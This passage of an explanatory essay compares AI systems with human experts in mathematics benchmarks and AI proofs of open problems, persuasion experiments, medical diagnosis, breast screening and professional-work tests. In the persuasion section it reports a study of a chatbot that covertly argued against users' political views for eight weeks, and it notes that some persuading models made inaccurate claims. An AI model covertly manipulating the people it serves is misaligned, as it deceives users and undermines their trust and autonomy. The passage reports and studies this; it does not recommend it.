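| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams, pooled | 8 | 35% |

In one afternoon's results, the model beat the average team but not the eight teams combined. The first result is fragile, because the model led by less than one problem and Epoch treats the two scores as roughly equal. The second is firmer, because the model solved no problem that all eight teams had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five problems, so pooling the two models would not have raised the AI score. However, the teams had up to eight attempts at each problem between them, and the model had one.

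The mathematicians all competed in teams, so the competition produced no individual scores. Four or five people with different specialities should usually solve more problems than any one of them would alone. The model would therefore probably have beaten most of the forty individually, but this is an inference.

### Why Epoch's range ran from 30% to 50%

Even for the 23 problems, Epoch thought the teams' average score was too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields, and the pooled score was too high, because it benefited from repeated attempts. It guessed that the fair figure was between 20% and 30%.

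The competition was also harder than the full benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full set. Epoch reweighted the results to match the full set, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%, giving the range of 30% to 50%.

Epoch was not confident in this adjustment, with good reason. The same reweighting predicts that o4-mini-medium would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it actually scored 19%. If the method overstates people's scores as much as the model's, the human range should be more like 15% to 27%. Time also complicates the comparison. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while people who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite one. The teams would presumably have done much better with a week instead of an afternoon.

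According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has since scored 50% on this part of the benchmark, which is the top of the range. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems. Some of the 23 competition problems probably had errors too, which could have lowered either side's score.

### A top tier without a human score

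Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 43 problems, 41 of which Epoch keeps private. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version, which corresponds to 40 out of 41. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%.

Tier 4 has no human baseline. The 2025 competition used only problems from the three lower tiers. For FrontierMath in general, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones several days. At two days each, 41 problems would take one person 82 working days, and no one specializes in all the fields they cover, so it is unsurprising that nobody has taken the whole test.

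There is an implicit human score, though, because each problem's author worked out its answer. Errors aside, the authors' pooled score is therefore 100%. Astra falls one problem short of that and almost certainly scores far above any individual, although no one has measured an individual's score. The score doesn't show how Astra compares with a specialist in that specialist's own field. To measure that, Epoch would have to give each problem to several people who had never seen it.

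The score also measures something narrower than mathematical research. The model submits an answer, often a whole number, and a program checks it. The model doesn't have to prove the answer is correct, so a well-founded guess gets full credit.

OpenAI has also drawn suspicion because it funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version of Tier 4, with their solutions, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back, whereas a leak would have produced a higher score on the 28.

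### Two problems that nobody had solved

The human score on an open problem is zero, however many people have tried it. An AI system that solves one has therefore done better than every mathematician so far, which is an any-human result for that problem. Two problems that were solved in the autumn of 2026 are among the most famous in mathematics. Both are Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

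The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

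OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. After hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, researchers set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on several easier questions. One of the easier questions was whether a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe, can break down in the same way. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the launch.

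Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built a flow out of infinitely many layers, each of which behaves well, and showed that the combination blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers made the outside force too rough to satisfy the rules of the prize problem. The agents completed the remaining step, which was to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

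A dispute over credit began at once. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Quanta reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to this work. OpenAI denies that they saw any of it before its release and recognises that the pair proved that result first. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which blowup occurs without an outside force.

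The dispute affects the comparison between AI and mathematicians as well as who gets credit. If unpublished human ideas reached the model, people contributed to the last step too. The rumour alone may have helped, because it gave OpenAI a reason to spend heavily on a problem most people would have expected to stay unsolved.

The second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. According to the hypothesis, the important zeros of a certain function, which all lie in a vertical strip, are on the strip's centre line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) explains that in October an OpenAI model ruled out zeros in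 a quarter of the strip. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community confirmed it the next day.

Alpöge and Claude had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He does not yet understand every argument in the proof, so Claude clearly did more than type up his ideas. Strictly, one mathematician working with an AI system proved something that no mathematician had proved without AI. This isn't evidence that Claude would have chosen the right direction alone.

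Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, may have been close. He had spent nearly 12 years on a proof without AI, and released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, considers the draft credible. If it can be completed, the Riemann hypothesis was within human reach, and Alpöge and Claude finished first. Saying that nobody had solved it by a certain date is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could.

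### Solved problems and attempted problems

A list of solved problems leaves out the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI announced ten major results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

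Some projects publish the number of attempts. In 2025 mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to try to improve on the best known solutions to 67 problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the number of times it beat, matched or fell short of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems after posing about 4,000 to an internal model. By its count, 63% of the 372 (about 234) are fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed. The true success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

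Adamczewski and Bloom ran the most controlled test. Bloom, who maintains a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected 68 open conjectures in advance for their difficulty and interest. Five AI models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five.

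The First Proof project uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In its second round, which tested four AI systems, 7 of the 10 problems had an AI solution that received at least one passing grade.

| Problems | Number attempted | AI result | Human result, by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 better, 36 equal, 8 worse | Best known solution |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | About 234 fully solved | None solved |
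| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 solved | None solved |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 passed | All solved |

Each test's entry in the last column limits what the test can show. On open problems, AI can beat or tie with people but can't lose to them, because nobody has solved the problems yet. Astra's 66 failures on the Erdős conjectures therefore count as ties. When people have already solved the problems, as in First Proof and FrontierMath, the best AI can do is tie with the person who set the problem. Of these four tests, only AlphaEvolve's allowed for a win, a tie or a loss, and all three occurred. Even there, Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months.

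A fair contest would use problems that are new to both sides and record how hard each side tries. The Erdős list comes fairly close, since anyone can work on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October, and OpenAI's October release accounts for many of these. But mathematicians had already had decades to work on most of the 68, and any problem they found manageable was no longer open, so the list consists of problems that people find hard.

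A problem can also seem hard partly because of its reputation or because few people have worked on it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and simple changes to known techniques were enough to solve them. Others it has solved, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous and had been the subject of many papers. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of these famous problems a watershed.

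The Riemann hypothesis is the best answer to the charge that AI's successes are problems selected after the fact. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, points out that people had named it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Nobody can say that someone picked it because AI happened to find it easy. But it is still one problem, and a system that can solve it may fail at others that a particular specialist could solve.

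Mathematicians also come up with good questions, a skill that a benchmark of stated conjectures does not measure. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them.

### One mathematician, a team or a field

The size of the AI side varies enormously. If all 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they would have spent 880,000 agent-hours, about what 440 people work in a year. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, and $3 million would employ 20 mathematicians for a year at $150,000 each. The agents' effort is therefore comparable to that of a large research community by hours, or a university department by cost, rather than that of a single mathematician.

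In four days, the agents completed a method that mathematicians had developed during the 90 years the problem was open, so comparing the two periods overstates what the agents did. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium problem to be solved, relied on a programme begun by Richard Hamilton. Every expert could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, so the AI's lead over other mathematicians is real for the final step, though not for the earlier steps, which people took.

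Other results come much closer to one AI against one person. The average result in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, and Adamczewski and Bloom's figures are similar. Astra disproved an Erdős conjecture about colouring infinite graphs in all six of its attempts, which each took 5 to 19 hours and cost $47 to $271.

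These cheap proofs are better evidence than Navier–Stokes for a claim about individuals, because a single mathematician could have spent the same hours on the same question. But their prices exclude failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all their attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures that Astra solved. A full account of human effort would likewise include the careers that people spent on these problems without solving them.

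According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet decided whether Alpöge, or anyone else, should receive the prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

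## Persuasion and medical diagnosis: beating a sample of experts

Persuasion and medical diagnosis have nothing like chess's rating list or mathematicians' agreed set of famous unsolved problems, so nobody knows who the best persuader or diagnostician in the world is. To compare AI with experts at these tasks, researchers have to recruit a sample of experts.

### Debaters, canvassers and the public

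*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and people tried to influence strangers by text. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten policies for the UK, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for the policy, without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the policy again. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers measured persuasion by how much higher people's final ratings were than the control group's, allowing for their starting views.

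The researchers tried unusually hard to find strong opponents for the AI. They recruited 132 ordinary members of the public, but they also held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth back. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

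The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI, with a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

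| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points, more than any group of people did, and led on all ten policies. The debaters improved by only one point after coaching, which could be due to chance.

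It is also unclear from the table who should count as an expert. The tournament's best amateurs did about as well as the canvassers and nearly as well as the debaters. Debaters train to impress judges with speeches, and canvassers mostly learn their trade in person, so neither group had spent years practising how to change a stranger's mind in a text chat. Their titles are only a rough guide to who would be best at it.

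### Whether any individual matched the AI

A few people could have been as persuasive as the AI even though the averages were lower. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the returning debaters had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

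This sounds like proof that the AI beat every individual, but the method makes high individual estimates unlikely. The debaters had only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, so luck could move someone's raw average by several points. To allow for this, the researchers' model pulls each person's average towards the average of their group. In its simplest form, the weight on a person's own results is

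τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

where τ is how much people's true persuasiveness varies within a group, σ is how much the results of single conversations vary, and *n* is the number of conversations. The researchers put τ at about 0.7 points across groups. The published margins of error suggest that σ is at least 15 points, in which case 18 conversations get a weight of 4% or less. The estimate for each debater is then almost the same as the debaters' average. It is no coincidence that the best individual estimate, 9.9, is so close to the coached debaters' average of 9.7.

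Still, the small value of τ suggests that there weren't a few brilliant debaters. They would probably have made the results vary more from one debater to the next, and the researchers found no more variation than chance would produce. When the researchers repeated the analysis without pulling anyone towards the average, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

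The AI beat the average of every group by a clear margin, and very probably beat nearly everyone who took part. One or two of those three could still be real exceptions. Even if σ is only 15, measuring one person to within about a point either way would take some 225 conversations, or more than 50 hours.

The evidence is weaker for people who did not take part. The statistical model predicts that a new recruit to any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. But even a chance of one in 10,000 would mean that about 5,500 of Britain's roughly 55 million adults could beat it. The prediction also assumes a normal distribution, which is least reliable at the extremes.

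Some accounts make the study sound broader than it was. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 462*, put it under the heading "AI can decisively out-persuade humans". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, wrote that the best AIs out-persuade "the best humans we can find", which is closer because it limits the comparison to people who could be found. The researchers have since narrowed their title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

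### Typing speed

The AI's lead seems to come largely from how much it can write, which is why the qualification about text matters. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words and made it wait 92 seconds, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

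The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the number of such claims was a very good predictor of persuasion. (The claims weren't always true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.)

Speed is a fair advantage in a text chat because it is part of being good at the task, just as fast calculation is part of being good at chess. But the format was hard on the human debaters. A reply of 54 words in 95 seconds is 34 words a minute, including reading and thinking time, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made people slower than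 they would be in settings where they can paste in prepared answers.

A spoken debate might therefore be closer, though we can't tell from these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, which suggests that speech wouldn't help people much. But that research didn't test whether speech lets a person fit more facts into a conversation. The human persuaders in the experiments were also strangers to their audience, so the AI may not be more persuasive than friends or others whom people already trust.

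### Money for charity

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from the same firm, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI increased donations by 17.2 pence per person compared with the control conversation, while the canvassers increased them by 6.4 pence.

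That makes the AI 2.7 times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from nothing to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence is more certain, with a range of 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers. Still, giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving one's own money, and the canvassing team's 22,583 real donors had given about £36.50 each.

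The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026. The effects of both the AI and the human persuaders on opinion had faded substantially, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### When nobody has agreed to a debate

Participants in these experiments had signed up for a conversation and earned about £12 an hour. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

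Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the researchers estimated the effects at 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is better or worse than people at covert persuasion. A person who had to wait for someone to mention an economic policy would presumably achieve little too. Besides being less secretive, an open conversation also guarantees that the person spends time on the subject. But the results show how much an AI's effect depends on the conditions. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have the open conversation.

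Tadepalli makes a similar argument from the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election and an advertisement isn't a conversation. A more useful figure comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters, where only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied.

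If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied all had a full conversation and moved by 13.9 points, as in the experiments, the average change among all targeted voters would be about 0.24 points (13.9 × 0.017). Canvassers who moved people by 6.9 points would match that if 3.4% of voters talked to them. An AI that is twice as persuasive per conversation can therefore still have a smaller effect per person approached. It might nevertheless have a larger effect per pound spent, because sending more texts costs so little.

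### Microsoft's test of doctors

In 2025 Microsoft reported that an AI system was four times as accurate as experienced doctors on difficult cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was built from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case provides the answers, and invents plausible results for any test that the published case doesn't mention. Another model marks the diagnosis out of 5, and 4 or more counts as correct.

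Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's model o3, without the panel, treated the antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered expensive scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

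The human participants were 21 doctors from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. On average, each doctor attempted 36 of the 56 most recent cases.

| Who | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Doctors, best individual | 41% | Not stated |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
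| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the doctors comes from o3, and the panel mainly cut diagnostic costs, by more than two thirds. The AI was scored on all 304 cases and the doctors on only 56, but this doesn't inflate the AI's lead, because the AI tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set.

The system beat every doctor in the sample, getting about twice as many cases right as the best of them. But all 21 doctors were generalists, and 17 worked in primary care. Family doctors usually refer patients with baffling illnesses to specialists, so diagnosing such cases is not normally their job.

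### Doctors without books or colleagues

The doctors also had to work without search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information. In practice, doctors look things up and ask colleagues for advice.

Microsoft gives several reasons for the rule. The cases are online, so doctors could have found the answers by searching. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which might have given hints. And the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, not that of the AI tools available to them. They describe the human result as a first approximation, and suggest that the system might be most useful in remote or poorly equipped places, where a doctor may have no specialist to ask.

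The worry about leaked answers is a good reason to ban web searches, but not to ban textbooks or a colleague who hasn't read the case. Testers could also use unpublished cases. As with the bar exam, a closed-book rule handicaps a person much more than a model, even though the AI had no search engine either.

Nori and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the whole range of these cases, and ask whether the AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Their data could partly answer this. The doctors made 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, so about 14 doctors tried each one. If each had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one would have been right in 95% of cases, more than MAI-DxO's best score. The real figure must be lower because the doctors' mistakes surely overlapped, and a team also has to recognise which of its members is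 right. But scoring the doctors' pooled diagnoses would show how much of the AI's lead depends on making them work alone.

The answer format also affects the size of the AI's lead. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), an older comparison, the model and the clinicians could each list up to ten possible diagnoses. The model's list included the right one 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for clinicians working without help, a ratio of less than two to one.

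The test also couldn't measure false alarms, because none of Microsoft's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A doctor who suspected a rare disease in every patient would do better on these cases than in general practice. The results support the claim that the AI is much better than a generalist working from memory at diagnosing rare and difficult diseases. That is a remarkable ability, but it is narrower than "four times as accurate as doctors" suggests.

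### Radiologists in their usual conditions

Breast screening allows a fairer comparison because radiologists have already read huge numbers of mammograms in their normal work. Researchers can give the same images to an AI and compare which cancers the radiologists and the AI found.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared AI with human readers on about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would also have recalled 65 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 55. The AI also detected a larger share of cancers than the readers' final joint decision. The study describes the AI's specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, as "noninferior", but the margin of five percentage points would allow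 about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 women.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a study in which an AI working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. This supports the claim that AI outperforms most specialists at this task, but rules out the claim that it outperforms all of them, since about 40 did at least as well. One Useful Thing suggests the name "Artificial Focused Intelligence" for AI at this stage, which beats the average expert at a task but not the best.

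The radiologists' score depends on how many of them read each mammogram, and many screening programmes use two. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers and the two readers together caught 73.9%. An AI that caught 70% would find more cancers than the first reader but fewer than the pair.

Taking part in a study also changes how people read mammograms. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used images from 379 women with cancer and 379 without. In ordinary screening, two readers had caught 61% of these cancers. In the study, pairs of readers caught 81% but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women, down from 98%, presumably because seeing cancer in half the images made them more suspicious. With AI support, they caught fewer cancers (75%) but cleared more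 of the healthy women (86%).

### Radiologists with AI

The best-known trial of AI in breast screening, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, tested whether AI helps radiologists, not whether it outperforms them. It randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI support. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, and pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%.

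Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups of the trial, so the result doesn't show that AI beat radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in one group, the AI sorted the images by risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, with the AI's findings to help them. The trial therefore compares one or two radiologists who have AI with two who don't.

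That is probably the most useful comparison for a health service deciding whether to buy the software. The women were ordinary screening patients, so the radiologists had no reason to expect an unusually high rate of cancer. False alarms did not increase. The rate was 1.5% in both groups in the interim results for the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

The detection percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of all those found at screening or diagnosed before the next one. Diagnoses between screenings were 12% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two groups were the same size, these figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble before the next screening, if ever.

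The trial can't show how the AI would have done alone, or whether the radiologists improved on its judgement. Finding out would take a third group of women whose mammograms only the AI read.

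## Professional work: beating experts at tasks and doing their jobs

Reading mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job, and an AI that reads them better than most radiologists may still be unable to do the rest. Tests of professional work differ in how much of a job they include, and their results vary widely. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at least as well as an experienced professional on 85% of the tasks in one test but succeeded at 13% of the tasks in another.

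### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

The 85% comes from GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP), and its subject is close to the "most economically valuable work" of OpenAI's Charter. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they built it:

1. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, healthcare and manufacturing.
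2. In each sector they looked for occupations that people do mostly on a computer, and kept those with the highest total pay. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, from film editors to social workers.
3. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and a record of promotion and recognition. These experts wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product.
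4. Other experts reviewed the tasks, which went through an average of five reviews each, with revisions in between.
5. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, another expert in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work from AI models and from the professional. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the tasks, in which a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage. The request lists which musicians sing, which ones listen through earpieces, and where the drummer wants the loudspeaker.

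At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Wins, ties and losses

These percentages add ties to wins, which can make a model look better than it is. If a model's work wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50%, its developer can truthfully say that the model matches or beats experts half the time, even though the experts match or beat the model 70% of the time.

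Two equally good professionals would each score above 50% on a "win or tie" measure if they sometimes tied, because a tie counts for both. If they tied in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly, each would win 40% and score 60%. In general, each would score (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties.

Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons with the professionals, so it was behind them however many of the rest were ties. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1%, so it was very probably ahead. It would only have matched them if about 70% of its comparisons had been ties, which seems unlikely for long and varied pieces of work.

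The verdicts are noisy. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed new graders comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured GPT-5. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

GDPval compares a model's work with one professional's work each time, so it is good evidence about how the model compares with a typical experienced professional but poor evidence about how it compares with the best in each field.

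### A ranking that leaves people out

GPT-5.5's score appears to be the latest published result against professionals. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results from a different ranking, GDPval-AA. In September, OpenAI listed no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

GDPval is easy to confuse with GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs on the same 220 tasks. GDPval-AA's judges compare one model's work with another's, and the company turns the results into Elo ratings, like those in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version fixes the scale by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. By the usual Elo formula, its work would be preferred to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. That percentage looks much like a GDPval score, but it compares the model with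 another model, not with a human expert.

An earlier version of the benchmark used human professional work to anchor its scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, criticised that version in June 2026 for relying on AI judges and for an unclear human rating.

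On the earlier version of GDPval-AA, GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, which corresponds to winning about four in five comparisons between them. Sol would therefore probably do better against professionals than GPT-5.5 did. The ratings can't show how much better, because they come from comparing models with each other, not with professionals.

### Tests that ask for finished work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole freelance projects. They hired freelancers on the platform Upwork to supply past work and added some projects from elsewhere, for a total of 240 in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Evaluators judged whether the AI's work met the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept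 it.

In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six of them. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% on GDPval dates from around the same time, and both tests count a tie with the human's work as a success. So the difference comes mainly from the work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering skills that many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas much of their own test is design, audio and video. (The 2.5% is over a year old and says little about current models.)

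As with Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the human score on the Remote Labor Index is 100% by construction, because a freelancer had already completed every project successfully. Another freelancer given the same brief might well have failed.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), from the software company Zapier, has no human score. It gives models office tasks that involve several of 47 simulated business applications. In one task, two meetings clash, and the model has to find the company's policy on which takes priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meetings' ID numbers. A program checks the final state of the applications and gives no credit for partly finished work.

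The best model scored 9.9% in April 2026. OpenAI reported that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 41.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 31.4%. GPT-5.5, which did well on GDPval, scored 12.9%.

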